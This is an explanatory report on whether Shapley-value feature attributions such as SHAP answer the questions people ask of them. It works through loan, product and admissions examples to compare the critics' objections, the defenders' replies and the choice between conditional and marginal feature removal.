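# Do Shapley Values Answer the Right Question? Objections to Shapley Feature Attribution and the Replies

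## What a Shapley attribution is and what people want to learn from it

Shapley attribution divides a model's output among its inputs. It comes from cooperative game theory, which studies how people who produce something together might share the proceeds, and it has become a standard way to explain single predictions in machine learning. A bank that wants to know why its model rejected a customer, or an auditor who suspects that a model relies on race or age, can compute one number per input to see whether each input pushed the output up or down, and how far. Critics hold that these numbers mislead because the calculation answers a narrower question than the ones people have in mind. Defenders reply that the narrower question is a good one, and that a method shouldn't be faulted for not answering the others.

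In this report, a model is a function $f$ that takes a list of values, called an input, and returns a number, called the prediction. Each position in the list is a feature, such as income, age or postcode. For a yes-or-no decision, the prediction can be 1 or 0. "Feature importance" is a loose name for any measure of how much a feature matters, whether across everyone the model scores or for one person's result, and "matters" has several senses in either case. The attributions in dispute mostly concern one person's result.

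### The formula

The mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced his value for games in 1953. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, gave the version that is easiest to calculate with. Players join a group one at a time in a random order, with all orders equally likely, and a player's value is the expected amount they add to the group's payoff when they join. Shapley called this the "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random".

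One of his examples is a market in gloves. A left glove and a right glove sell for a dollar as a pair, and a single glove is worth nothing. Suppose one trader has a left glove and two others have a right glove each. The left-glove trader completes a pair unless he arrives first, so he adds a dollar in four of the six possible orders and his value is 2/3. Each right-glove trader adds a dollar only if he arrives second, after the left-glove trader. This happens in one of the six orders, so his value is 1/6.

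In symbols, let $v(S)$ be the payoff to a group $S$, and let $P_{i,\pi}$ be the players who come before player $i$ in the order $\pi$. With $n$ players the value of $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\pi}\left[v(P_{i,\pi}\cup\{i\}) - v(P_{i,\pi})\right]$$

Many orders put the same set of players ahead of $i$. The members of a set $S$ can line up in $|S|!$ ways before $i$, and everyone else can line up in $(n-|S|-1)!$ ways after, so the average over orders is also a weighted sum over subsets of the set $N$ of all players:

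$$\phi_i = \sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\left[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\right]$$

With three players, the weight is 1/3 on joining nobody, 1/6 on joining each of the other two alone, and 1/3 on joining both. In general, with $n$ players, every size of group that a player can join gets the same total weight, $1/n$. What a player adds when joining nobody therefore counts as much as what it adds when joining everybody else, which matters a good deal when the players are features.

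### From players to features

To apply the formula to a model, treat the features as players and choose a payoff function, a rule $v(S)$ that gives a number to each set $S$ of known features. (The literature also calls it a value function or a characteristic function.) The usual choice is the model's expected output when only the features in $S$ are known:

$$v(S) = E[f(X)\mid X_S = x_S]$$

When all the features are known, this is just the prediction $f(x)$. When none are, it is the baseline, the output with which the calculation compares the prediction, and under this rule the baseline is the model's average output. Shapley's games start from a payoff of zero. A model's average output is seldom zero, so what the features share is the gap between prediction and baseline:

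$$f(x) = v(\varnothing) + \phi_1 + \dots + \phi_n$$

The survey *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Approaches* (2021) includes an example from a credit-default model. For one randomly chosen case, the model's output was 1.00, compared with an average of 0.53 over the data set. The Shapley attribution divided the difference of 0.47 among the features, assigning 0.36 to the current unpaid balance on the loan.

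The formula has a particular claim to attention because of a uniqueness theorem. Once the payoff function is fixed, it is the only rule for sharing out the gap that has all of these properties:

- **Efficiency:** the scores add up to the prediction minus the baseline.
- **Symmetry:** two features that add the same amount to every set of other features get the same score.
- **Dummy:** a feature that adds nothing to any set gets a score of zero.
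- **Additivity:** if one payoff function is the sum of two others, its scores are the sums of their scores.

If a lender averages the outputs of two models, additivity means that each feature's score for the combined model is the average of its scores for the two, as Frye, Feige and Rowat (2019) explain in *Asymmetric Shapley values*. Additivity is also the property with the weakest intuitive support. In *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) note that the sum of two games has no very natural meaning, and they quote a game theory textbook that calls the axiom "mathematically convenient". Without additivity, other ways of sharing credit among the features become possible.

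All four properties are stated in terms of the payoff function, so they apply to the model only through it. People have chosen this function in different ways. Some early work retrained the model on every subset of features and compared the results. Later methods keep one trained model and fill in the unknown features with values from the data, chosen either with or without regard to the known features (the two rules agree when the features are independent). Because the payoff function can vary, the uniqueness theorem leaves many different Shapley attributions of the same prediction, as Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) point out in *The many Shapley values for model explanation*. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of these methods, describes the payoff function as often the most consequential modelling choice.

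### SHAP

By 1987, statisticians were dividing up the fit of a linear regression by averaging over orderings of the predictors, and by the mid-2010s several groups had applied the idea to single predictions. It became widely used only after Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, put these methods into one framework and named it SHAP, for SHapley Additive exPlanations. SHAP is also the name of the Python package that implements the framework, which is designed to explain the output of any machine-learning model. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), among SHAP's most severe critics, call it ubiquitous in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*.

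Lundberg and Lee showed that several existing explanation methods share one form, a baseline plus one score per feature. They then proved that the Shapley formula is the only method of this form with three properties. The first is that the baseline and the scores add up to the model's output, and the second is that features absent from the input score zero. The third, consistency, requires that a feature's score not fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before, whatever other features are present.

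For a linear model with independent features, the score of feature $j$ is $w_j(x_j - E[x_j])$, its weight in the model times the difference between this person's value and the average. A feature with a very large weight therefore scores zero for anyone whose value is average. Even in this simplest case, the score depends on the person's position relative to a baseline as well as on the weight.

For most other models, exact scores take a lot of computation because $n$ features have $2^n$ subsets, which is more than a million for 20 features. SHAP therefore usually estimates the scores by sampling or exploits the structure of a particular kind of model. Sampled scores vary from run to run, which is a nuisance, but *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) observes that the exact scores are unique once the model, the input and the payoff function are given. The dispute over whether Shapley attributions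 answer the right question concerns those exact scores, so more sampling would not settle it.

### A loan with two features

The dispute arises even in a model small enough to work out by hand. The model approves a loan (output 1) if the applicant has a high income or a guarantor, someone who agrees to repay if the borrower does not. Otherwise it refuses (output 0). Suppose one applicant has a high income and no guarantor, so the model approves the loan. Suppose also that all four combinations of income and guarantor are equally likely, so the two features are independent.

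The payoff function then has four values:

- With nothing known, three of the four combinations lead to approval, so $v(\text{none}) = 3/4$.
- With the high income known, approval is certain, so $v(\text{income}) = 1$.
- With only the missing guarantor known, everything hangs on the income, so $v(\text{guarantor absent}) = 1/2$.
- With both known, $v(\text{both}) = 1$.

There are two orders in which the features can become known.

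| Order | Income adds | Absent guarantor adds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Income first | 1 − 3/4 = 1/4 | 1 − 1 = 0 |
| Guarantor first | 1 − 1/2 = 1/2 | 1/2 − 3/4 = −1/4 |
| Average | 3/8 | −1/8 |

The scores are 3/8 for the income and −1/8 for the absent guarantor. They sum to 1/4, the gap between the prediction of 1 and the baseline of 3/4, as efficiency requires. (The income scores more than the whole gap because it has to make up for the negative score of the guarantor.)

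Additivity is needed to single out the Shapley scores here. A rule that splits the gap equally among all the features that are not dummies would give 1/8 to each and still satisfy efficiency, symmetry and the dummy property. The dummy property doesn't make the guarantor's score zero either. The absent guarantor adds nothing once the income is known, but it lowers the expected output when the income is unknown, and a feature with even one such effect is not a dummy.

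The scores also depend on the baseline. Instead of using the average, we can compare the applicant with a particular reference applicant, whose values replace the unknown features. Against someone with neither a high income nor a guarantor, whom the model refuses, the income scores 1 and the absent guarantor scores 0. Against someone with a guarantor but no high income, whom the model also approves, the scores are 1/2 and −1/2. Against someone with a high income, with or without a guarantor, both scores are 0. Averaging over the four reference applicants gives 3/8 and −1/8 again, so the guarantor's entire negative score comes from the comparison with the applicant who has a guarantor but no high income.

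### What people ask of the scores

People want explanations of automated decisions for quite different reasons. Kumar and colleagues take over a list from the legal scholarship of Selbst and Barocas: respect for the person who is subject to the decision, help in getting a different result, and a basis for arguing about whether the model's rules are acceptable. Developers have concerns of their own, such as whether the model relies on an accident of the training data. A reader of the loan scores might have any of these questions in mind:

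- How much did each value move the output, on average over the orders in which the values could become known?
- Which values guaranteed the approval, whatever the others might have been?
- Why did the model approve the loan rather than refuse it?
- What would have to change for the decision to come out differently?
- Which features does a model need in order to predict well?
- What caused the approval?

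The scores 3/8 and −1/8 answer the question about averages, by construction. If the question is what guarantees the approval, the answer is the high income alone, because with it the model approves with or without a guarantor. The absent guarantor plays no part in that guarantee, but its score is not zero. Létoffé and colleagues treat the question about the guarantee as the proper "Why?" question and distinguish it from assigning relative importance, which is what SHAP does.

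Someone who asks why the model approved our applicant rather than refused them wants a comparison with refusal, but the default baseline is 3/4, a decision no applicant ever receives. Kumar and colleagues raise the general difficulty that an average output may not correspond to any case that could occur. The only applicant the model refuses has neither income nor a guarantor and differs from ours only in income, so income is the answer. With that refused applicant as the baseline, income scores 1 and the guarantor scores 0, which matches this answer. The formula can therefore be used to answer the question if somebody chooses a suitable baseline.

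Losing the income would change the decision, but gaining a guarantor would not. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* gives the usual reading of the scores, in which the size reflects how much a feature influences the prediction and the sign gives the direction. On that reading, an applicant who sees −1/8 next to "no guarantor" could reasonably conclude that finding one would have improved her result. She would be wrong, because her output is already 1 and would stay there.

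But the guarantor matters a great deal when a developer is choosing features for a model. A model that approved everybody would agree with this one on three of the four combinations. A model that used only income would do no better, because it would have to guess for applicants without a high income and would be wrong about half of them. The same is true of a model that used only the guarantor. A model needs both features to get all four right, and a developer could not learn this from this one applicant's scores, 3/8 and −1/8.

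A simple test of causation is whether the outcome would have happened without the feature. By that test, the income caused the approval and the missing guarantor did not. This agrees with the answer about the guarantee only because the applicant has just one of the two qualifications. If she also had a guarantor, each qualification would guarantee the approval by itself, but removing just one would not change the outcome.

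There is evidence that people who work with these scores do not keep such questions separate. Kumar and colleagues describe a study by Kaur and colleagues (2020), *Interpreting interpretability*, which observed and surveyed data scientists using tools including the SHAP package. Many participants did not accurately understand what the scores represent but still used them to judge whether a model was ready for deployment. This finding is about users, and better training might fix the problem. It is harder to say whether the −1/8 is itself a fault. To the applicant, it looks like a mark against her for something that made no difference. But to somebody who had learned only that she had no guarantor, that fact would have been informative, because it lowered the chance of approval from 3/4 to 1/2.

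## The averaging question that Shapley values answer

Defenders of Shapley attribution can start from the person at the end of the loan example, who knows one fact about the applicant and not the other. If a loan officer has the model but hasn't opened the applicant's file, her best forecast of the output is the model's average, 3/4. She reads the file one line at a time and revises her forecast after each line, and when she has read everything, her forecast equals the model's prediction. A feature's Shapley score answers the question of how far reading its line moves her forecast, averaged over all the orders in which she could read the lines.

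The averaging question has one answer once the payoff function is fixed, and finding it doesn't require a definition of "importance". A defender of Shapley values can accept that the applicant might misread her −1/8 as advice to find a guarantor and still hold that the number is correct.

The average is most useful to someone who needs shares that add up to a total and has no reason to put one factor before another. Suppose a shop raises its price from 10 to 12 dollars while its sales grow from 100 units to 150, so that revenue rises from 1,000 dollars to 1,800. The price rise accounts for 200 dollars of the increase if we apply it first, to the old sales, and for 300 if we apply it second, to the new sales. Neither order is the correct one, and averaging them gives 250 dollars to the price and 550 to the sales, which add up to the full 800. Of that increase, 100 dollars arises only because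 both went up, and the average gives half of it to each. *Explaining the "Why"* (2026) uses the Shapley value for this kind of task, dividing the change in a measure among the factors behind it. A developer who wants a complete breakdown of why a model priced one house 80,000 dollars above the average is in a similar position.

The case for treating all orders alike is weaker when one feature causes another. Frye, Feige and Rowat propose averaging only over orders that put causes before their effects.

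### When the order makes no difference

For some models the averaging question has the same answer as several others that people care about. Take a linear model with independent features,

$$f(x) = b_0 + b_1x_1 + \dots + b_dx_d$$

When only the features in $S$ are known, each unknown feature contributes its average:

$$v(S) = b_0 + \sum_{j\in S} b_jx_j + \sum_{j\notin S} b_jE[X_j]$$

Learning the value of feature $i$ replaces $E[X_i]$ with $x_i$ and leaves every other term as it was, so

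$$v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S) = b_i(x_i - E[X_i])$$

The right-hand side does not depend on the set $S$, so the feature adds the same amount wherever it comes in the order, and the Shapley score is an average of identical numbers. If a model adds 10 dollars of monthly rent per square metre and the average flat has 60 square metres, a flat of 80 square metres gets a score of 200 dollars for its size. The predicted rent would also fall by 200 dollars if the flat shrank to the average size and nothing else changed. Here the score answers a what-if question as well as the averaging question, and people may have learned from such cases to read Shapley scores as answers to what-if questions.

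*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) notes that the formula applies to marginal removal, which replaces missing features with values drawn without regard to the known ones. Under that rule, the formula holds even when features are dependent. Conditional removal, which draws the missing values conditional on the known ones, produces different scores when features are correlated.

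The same cancellation works when the effects are curves instead of straight lines. A generalized additive model, or GAM, adds up one curve per feature, $f(x) = b_0 + g_1(x_1) + \dots + g_d(x_d)$. Feature $i$ then gets a score of $g_i(x_i) - E[g_i(X_i)]$, the height of its curve at this person's value minus the curve's average height. Bordt and von Luxburg (2022), in *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back*, proved that Shapley scores recover a GAM's curves in this way under marginal removal or when the features are independent. They also trained a GAM on a travel data set, ran the SHAP package with its default settings, and found that the estimated scores for one feature lay almost exactly on the curve the model had learned.

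Mindful Modeler's *Should we stop interpreting ML models because XAI methods are imperfect?* bases a practical defence on this agreement (XAI is short for explainable AI). The post objects to "explainability perfectionism", the view that nobody should use a method until researchers have settled what it measures. It argues that SHAP scores can't be all that mysterious, since they reproduce the slope of a linear model and the curve of a GAM. It also argues that a scenario in which a method misleads doesn't show that the method does more harm than good overall. That seems right, although the author concedes that nobody has measured the overall balance. The author also concedes that interpretation becomes "a bit tricky" when features interact, which they do in all of the critics' best examples.

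### A product of features

Kumar and colleagues chose a model that is nothing but interaction, the product $f(x) = x_1x_2\cdots x_d$, with independent features that each average zero. If only the features in $S$ are known, the expected output is

$$v(S) = \prod_{j\in S}x_j \prod_{j\notin S}E[X_j]$$

A single unknown feature makes the product zero, so $v(S) = 0$ for every set except the full one, where it equals $f(x)$. The loan officer's forecast would stay at zero until she read the last line, then jump to the prediction. Each feature comes last in $1/d$ of the orders, so each gets a score of $f(x)/d$, whatever its value.

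For the input (10, 1, 0.1) the output is 1 and all three scores are 1/3.

| Value of the feature | Score | Output if this value rises by 0.1 | Output if this value moves to its average, 0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 1/3 | 1.01 | 0 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 1.1 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 1/3 | 2 | 0 |

Kumar and colleagues have in mind someone who wants to know which change in the data would move the prediction most. Three equal scores are no help with this, because adding 0.1 to the smallest value doubles the output, while adding it to the largest barely changes it. A defender would look at the last column instead. Moving any of the three values to its average reduces the output to zero, so the features deserve the same score.

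The example also has limited scope, because the equal split comes from the zero averages. If each feature averaged 1, the baseline would be 1, and the same model and input would give scores of 4.95, 0 and −4.95. Those scores are informative because the value of 10 is far above average and pushes the output up, the value of 1 is average, and the value of 0.1 is below average and pulls the output back down. So multiplication alone doesn't make the scores useless. However, people often subtract the mean from each feature before training a model, which makes the averages zero.

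### The objection to additivity

Kumar and colleagues connect the problem to the additivity axiom, which rules out an equal split among the features that aren't dummies. Consider $f(x) = 10x_1 + x_2$ at the input (1, 1), where both features have an average of zero. The Shapley scores are 10 and 1, whereas an equal split gives each feature 5.5 and hides that one weight is ten times the other. Additivity therefore makes the scores more informative for a linear model. But Kumar and colleagues argue that, for someone who wants to know the effect of changing a feature, Shapley scores are as uninformative about non-additive models as the equal split is about linear ones. If they are right, Shapley attribution has a built-in bias toward additive models, even though its users value it for working with any model.

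The product example alone can't support this objection, because the three scores of one third follow without additivity. Every incomplete set has a payoff of zero, so the features all add the same amounts to the same sets, and symmetry requires equal scores. Efficiency requires the scores to add up to 1. Anyone who dislikes the result has to give up symmetry or efficiency, or change the payoff function, which already omits the difference between 10 and 0.1 before the Shapley formula is applied. Some of the harshest critics have chosen to change the payoff function. *The Explanation Game* (2025) argues for redefining SHAP scores rather than abandoning Shapley values.

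The uniqueness theorem also does not depend on additivity. Lundberg and Lee's version, based on a theorem by the game theorist Young, replaces additivity with consistency, the requirement that a feature's score not fall when its contributions rise. In their proof, Lundberg and Lee mistakenly claimed that consistency makes the symmetry axiom redundant. *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (2025), a thesis, gives a counterexample showing that symmetry is still necessary.

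Consistency is much easier to defend than a principle about adding two games together, which weakens the complaint that Shapley scores rest on a mathematical convenience. But both sets of axioms lead to the same formula, so the other complaint still applies: the scores give little information about the effect of changing a feature in a model with strong interactions.

### What one score per feature leaves out

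To see where the interactions go, split the payoff function into effects that belong to single features and effects that belong only to groups. The effect of a group $S$ is whatever remains of its payoff after subtracting the baseline and the effects of all its smaller subgroups. Call it $m(S)$. The Shapley score is then

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S\ni i} \frac{m(S)}{|S|}$$

A feature's Shapley value is its own effect plus an equal share of every interaction it takes part in. In *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory*, Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues (2024) use this form to compare many explanation methods. Functional ANOVA splits a function into these individual and interaction effects.

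In the loan example, the high income has an effect of 1/4 by itself, and the absent guarantor has an effect of −1/4. Their interaction adds 1/4, because the absent guarantor does no harm once the officer knows about the income. Shapley values split the interaction equally between the two features, so the income gets 3/8 and the absent guarantor gets −1/8.

The equal sharing can't be undone from the scores alone. As Bordt and von Luxburg note, different functions can produce the same scores, and a feature can score zero while taking part in several interactions with opposite signs. A year after their critique of the axioms, the same four researchers proposed a way to measure what has gone missing. Kumar, Scheidegger and colleagues (2021), in *Shapley Residuals*, compare two models at the input (1, 1, 1), with independent features that average zero:

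$$f_1(x) = x_1 + x_2 + x_3 \qquad f_2(x) = x_1 + 2x_2x_3$$

Both models output 3, and every feature scores 1 in both. But raising $x_2$ to 2 adds 1 to the first model's output and 2 to the second's.

Their other invented case is more worrying. A model decides admissions from gender $g$, which is −1 for men and 1 for everyone else, and department $d$, which is 1 or −1. It computes $g + d - 2gd$ and admits the applicant if the result is above zero. A woman who applies to department 1 gets 0 and is rejected. A man who applies to the same department gets 2 and is admitted. If both features average zero and are independent, her gender contributes 1 by itself and −1 as its half of the interaction, so its score is 0. The department's score is also 0, for the same reason. An auditor who looked only at her scores would see no sign of discrimination.

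A Shapley residual shows how far a feature is from adding the same amount to every set of known features. Each set can be pictured as a corner of a cube, with an edge between two corners when their sets differ by one feature. Each edge where feature $i$ is added gets the amount that $i$ adds there, and every other edge gets zero. The best-fitting payoff function is the one whose changes along the edges are closest to these numbers by least squares. Its total rise from the empty set to the full set is the Shapley score of $i$. The residual is the list of differences, one for each edge, between the assigned number and the fitted function's change.

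In the loan example, income adds 1/4 on one of its edges and 1/2 on the other. The fitted function rises by 3/8 in total, which is income's score, and its change along each edge of the square is off by 1/16. In the first of the two three-feature models, all the residuals are zero. In the second, $x_1$ and the pair $\{x_2, x_3\}$ have zero residuals, but $x_2$ and $x_3$ individually do not. A developer can conclude that $x_1$ acts independently and that the other two features interact only with each other.

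Kumar and colleagues also found the effect in a model trained on real data, a small decision tree that predicts from the light level and the hour whether someone is in an office. In one case the average output was 0.24. Learning that the light level was 320 raised the expected output to 0.40 if the hour was unknown, but lowered it from 0.25 to 0.01 if the hour was already known to be 10. The two changes are +0.16 and −0.24, and their average is −0.04. The feature's large residual is a reason not to treat it as unimportant just because this average is small.

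Computing an exact residual requires the payoff of every set of features, which limits the method to about 20 or 30 features. Kumar and colleagues say that nobody has yet studied whether people make better decisions when they are given residuals. Under conditional removal, correlation between features also produces residuals, even if the model is linear.

Defenders can answer that any method that gives one number per feature would have the same problem. Three features have seven non-empty sets, each with its own payoff, and three scores can't preserve seven independent numbers. With 20 features, 20 scores have to summarize more than a million payoffs. Defenders can also point out that a company's average salary isn't false just because it leaves out a lot about the company.

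Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg (2024), in *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics*, take the comparison with summary statistics seriously but don't use it to defend SHAP. They argue that a statistic has an interpretation only if it captures an intuitive concept and the link between the two is clear. Counterfactual explanations pass this test because they show what would have to change to get a different prediction. Feature attributions fail it, in their view, because the methods are all presented as finding the important features but often disagree, so they can't all be capturing the same concept. This is a good argument against treating "which features are important?" as a single question. It has less force against someone who claims only to answer the question about average changes in a forecast.

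It is harder to say what the size of a score corresponds to. *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (2025) reports that the statisticians Verdinelli and Wasserman criticize Shapley values as measures of predictive power because their weighted combinations are so complex that the magnitudes match no tangible property, such as a feature's effect in the model or the percentage of variance it explains. There is a good reply for the predictions of an additive model, because each score is the feature's effect minus its average effect. When features interact, the score is an average over the orders in which the features could be read. Usually nobody reads them in any order, so it is harder to say who needs that average.

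### Scores for groups of features

If one score per feature is too few, we can score groups of features as well. Bordt and von Luxburg define a family of such scores, called n-Shapley values, for all groups of up to $n$ features. With $n = 1$, they are the ordinary Shapley scores. With $n = 2$, pairs also get scores. With $n$ equal to the number of features, no effect has to be divided among smaller groups, so the scores are the full list of effects $m(S)$. For every $n$, the scores and the baseline add up to the prediction.

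Scores for pairs of features are enough to resolve the examples above. In $x_1 + 2x_2x_3$ at (1, 1, 1), $x_1$ now gets 1, $x_2$ and $x_3$ get 0 individually, and the pair of them gets 2. The rejected applicant's gender and department get 1 each, and their combination gets −2, so the auditor knows to examine how the model combines the two.

Several interaction indices exist, and they divide up the leftover interactions differently. Shapley-Taylor indices, for example, measure the effects of smaller groups with no other features known. Kumar and colleagues show that two features may then appear not to interact as a pair, even though they do once a third is known. The index records this interaction only under the group of three. A residual would flag each feature involved but would not assign a value to the group. The choice between indices matters less for simpler models. Bordt and von Luxburg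 proved that if a model has no interactions among more than $n$ features, then n-Shapley values, Shapley-Taylor indices and another index called Faith-Shap all agree at order $n$, under the same conditions as for the curves of a GAM.

These lists soon get too long for readers to follow. Ten features have 45 pairs and 120 triples, and Fumagalli and colleagues acknowledge that the full decomposition is difficult to interpret because the number of effects doubles with every added feature. The estimates also get worse as the groups get larger. Bordt and von Luxburg tested their estimates on artificial checkerboard functions, whose only effect is one interaction among a chosen number of features. They could estimate a three-way interaction precisely and reliably detect a seven-way one, but measuring the seven-way interaction precisely would have taken an impractically large number of samples.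 With too few samples, the method reported nonexistent effects for smaller groups of features.

How much this matters in practice depends on how strongly features interact in the models people train. Bordt and von Luxburg compared GAMs, boosted trees, random forests and nearest-neighbour classifiers (which decide a case by looking at the most similar past cases) on four small data sets. The GAMs, which had no interactions, predicted fairly well, though on the more complex data sets some model with interactions was usually slightly more accurate. The nearest-neighbour classifiers had very strong interactions but tended to be less accurate than the GAMs. So a feature's ordinary Shapley score can be close to its own effect in one model and consist mostly of shares in interactions in another, even when the two models are about equally accurate. Bordt and von Luxburg do not claim that Shapley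 values suit every function.

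## How removing features fixes the question an attribution answers

A loan officer reading an applicant's file line by line can guess the lines she hasn't read from the ones she has, or she can fill them in from other people's files, ignoring what she has read. If income and guarantors are independent, the choice makes no difference, because learning that the applicant has no guarantor tells her nothing about the income. In most real data the features are related, and the two methods give different Shapley scores for the same applicant and the same model.

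### Three choices

A trained model needs a value for every feature, so nobody can simply leave one out and see what happens. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, examined 26 explanation methods that imitate leaving features out, and found that three choices specify each of them:

- how to remove features, for example by setting them to zero, by drawing replacement values from the data, or by training another model without them
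- which behaviour of the model to measure, such as its output for one person, the error in that output, or its average error over a data set
- how to summarize the results in a form short enough to read

The removal rule and the model behaviour together define the payoff function, and the Shapley formula is one way to summarize it. Any removal rule can go with any behaviour and any summary, and Covert and colleagues built more than 60 new methods by mixing them. The table shows six existing methods. KernelSHAP is a practical version of SHAP that works for any model, and L2X is short for "learning to explain".

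| Method | How it removes features | What it measures | How it summarizes | Question it answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| KernelSHAP | Draws values without regard to the known ones | Output for one input | Shapley value | How far does putting in this value move the output, averaged over the orders? |
| LossSHAP | Draws values given the known ones | Error for one input | Shapley value | How much closer to the truth does knowing this value bring the output, averaged over the orders? |
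| Occlusion | Sets them to zero | Output for one input | Removes one feature at a time | How much does the output change if we blank out this feature alone? |
| Permutation test | Draws values without regard to the known ones | Average error over a data set | Removes one feature at a time | How much worse does the model predict if we scramble this feature? |
| Feature ablation | Trains a new model without them | Average error over a data set | Removes one feature at a time | How much worse does a model trained without this feature predict? |
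| L2X | Trains a second model to imitate the first when features are missing | Distance from the full output for one input | Picks a set of a given size | Which few features come closest to reproducing the output by themselves? |

The summary matters even in the original loan example. If we score each feature only by removing it from the complete file, the high income scores 1/2 and the absent guarantor scores 0, instead of the Shapley scores of 3/8 and −1/8. So a different summary of the same payoffs could satisfy an applicant who objects that the missing guarantor made no difference to her. But if she had both a high income and a guarantor, that summary would give neither any credit for the approval.

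Changing which model behaviour is explained can reverse the signs of the scores. For example, the output of 1 could be a forecast that the applicant will repay, when in fact she defaults. If the payoff is minus the squared error of the forecast, the income scores −19/32 and the absent guarantor scores 5/32. The income's score is negative because the income raised the forecast, making it less accurate.

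### Guessing the missing values or drawing them blindly

Most of the argument has been about the removal rule, particularly the choice between conditional and marginal removal. Changing the population of applicants shows how the two differ. Half now have a high income and no guarantor, a quarter have a guarantor but no high income, and a quarter have neither, so nobody has both. The model and the applicant are the same as before, and the applicant has a high income and no guarantor.

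| Known features | Payoff, conditional removal | Payoff, marginal removal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 3/4 | 3/4 |
| High income | 1 | 1 |
| No guarantor | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |
| **Score of the income** | 7/24 | 3/8 |
| **Score of the absent guarantor** | −1/24 | −1/8 |

The payoffs differ only when the officer knows the applicant has no guarantor. Under conditional removal, she looks at the applicants without one, who make up three quarters of all applicants. Two thirds of them have a high income, so she forecasts 2/3. Under marginal removal, she draws an income from the whole population, where half have a high income, and forecasts 1/2.

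The correct forecast is 2/3, not 1/2. Someone who defends Shapley scores as average revisions of a forecast should therefore prefer conditional removal, which Covert and colleagues argue is the only removal rule consistent with the axioms of probability. The 1/2 correctly answers a question about the model's inputs, namely what fraction of applications the model would approve if we typed "no guarantor" into all of them and left the incomes alone.

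Marginal removal also requires evaluating the model on unrealistic applications. To compute the payoff of the high income, it draws a guarantor for a quarter of the copies, although no applicant has both a high income and a guarantor. This model approves all of those copies, so they do no harm in this example.

### Credit for a feature the model ignores

*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) gives a simple argument against conditional removal. A model has two inputs, each 0 or 1, and its output is just the first one. In the data the two inputs are always equal, and each is 1 half the time. For the input (1, 1), knowing either value raises the expected output from 1/2 to 1, because the other input must also be 1. Conditional removal therefore gives each feature 1/4, although the model never uses the second. Marginal removal gives the first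 feature 1/2 and the second 0.

Sundararajan and Najmi had already raised this objection in *The many Shapley values for model explanation* and shown that the problem arises in practice. They trained a linear model on data from 442 diabetes patients, using Lasso, a form of regression that sets many weights to exactly zero. The model kept three of the ten features, but conditional removal also gave nonzero scores to the other seven. They warn that somebody conducting a fairness review could conclude from such a score that the model relies on a feature its developers had deliberately kept out.

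The dummy property doesn't prevent this, because the unused feature does change the payoff when little else is known. Sundararajan and Najmi want the properties to hold for the model itself. They recommend Baseline Shapley, which replaces missing values with those of one reference input, and they prove that it is the only method with a list of properties stated in terms of the model. Besides dummy, symmetry and a version of additivity, the list requires that a change of units, say from Celsius to Fahrenheit, leave the scores alone, and that raising a feature's value not lower its score if the model's output never falls as that feature rises. Averaging these scores over reference inputs drawn from the data gives marginal removal. (Choosing a single reference input also settles which alternative outcome the scores refer to, a separate matter.)

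Their other complaint is about sparse data. Suppose we estimate a conditional expectation by averaging the model's output over the people in the data who match on the known features. If nobody else shares this patient's exact blood pressure, or her exact value for any other feature, then any one feature singles her out. Whichever feature comes first in the order gets credit for the whole gap between baseline and prediction, so averaging over all the orders gives every feature the same score. Sundararajan and Najmi report that adding a tiny amount of noise to the diabetes data gives all ten features equal scores. Averaging over near matches avoids the problem, but the scores then depend on how close a match has to be. This objection seems weaker to me, since it is about estimating a distribution from few data points.

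 A better estimate would answer it, though different estimates give different scores and it is hard to say which to trust.

Janzing and colleagues argue for marginal removal on causal grounds. They distinguish a person's real features from the values fed into the model. A person's real income may affect whether they have a guarantor, or something else may affect both, but the model's inputs determine its output without affecting each other. We can therefore find an input's effect by setting it to a value while the other inputs keep their usual joint distribution. The expected output after this intervention is exactly the payoff under marginal removal, and we can compute it without knowing anything about real-world causes.

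Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP's payoffs by conditional removal and used marginal removal as an approximation, because conditional expectations are hard to compute. Janzing and colleagues argue that marginal removal is the correct definition, and that attempts to improve SHAP by estimating the conditional expectations more accurately are therefore flawed.

Sundararajan and Najmi disagree with Janzing and colleagues about symmetry, though both groups criticize conditional removal. For example, the model $x_1 + x_2$ might have independent features that can each be 1 or 2. If the first is 2 in 90% of cases and the second in 10%, their scores at the input (2, 2) are 0.1 and 0.9. Sundararajan and Najmi consider this a failure because the model treats the two features alike and their values are equal. Janzing and colleagues reply that a value further from its average contributes more to an unusual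 output. They are right if the question is why the output differs from the average. If the input is instead compared with the single reference input (1, 1), each feature scores 1.

### Inputs that cannot exist

The main objection to marginal removal is that it tests the model on inputs that could never occur. Kumar and colleagues give the example of two independent features with mean zero and a third that is their product, $X_3 = X_1X_2$. When marginal removal keeps the first two values and draws the third from the data, the third almost certainly won't equal the product of the first two. No such input appears in the training data, so the model's output for it may be arbitrary, but that output still goes into the scores.

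One simple model outputs $x_3$ and another outputs $x_1x_2$, but they agree on every input that can occur. Both output 2 at the input (1, 2, 2), and the baseline is 0.

| Model | Scores of $x_1$, $x_2$, $x_3$ under marginal removal | Scores under conditional removal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $x_3$ | 0, 0, 2 | 1/3, 1/3, 4/3 |
| $x_1x_2$ | 1, 1, 0 | 1/3, 1/3, 4/3 |

Marginal removal gives the two models different scores. Conditional removal gives them the same scores because it only uses their outputs on inputs that occur. A programmer who wants to know which columns the model uses needs the marginal scores, but the difference between the two rows is irrelevant to someone who cares only about how the model treats real cases.

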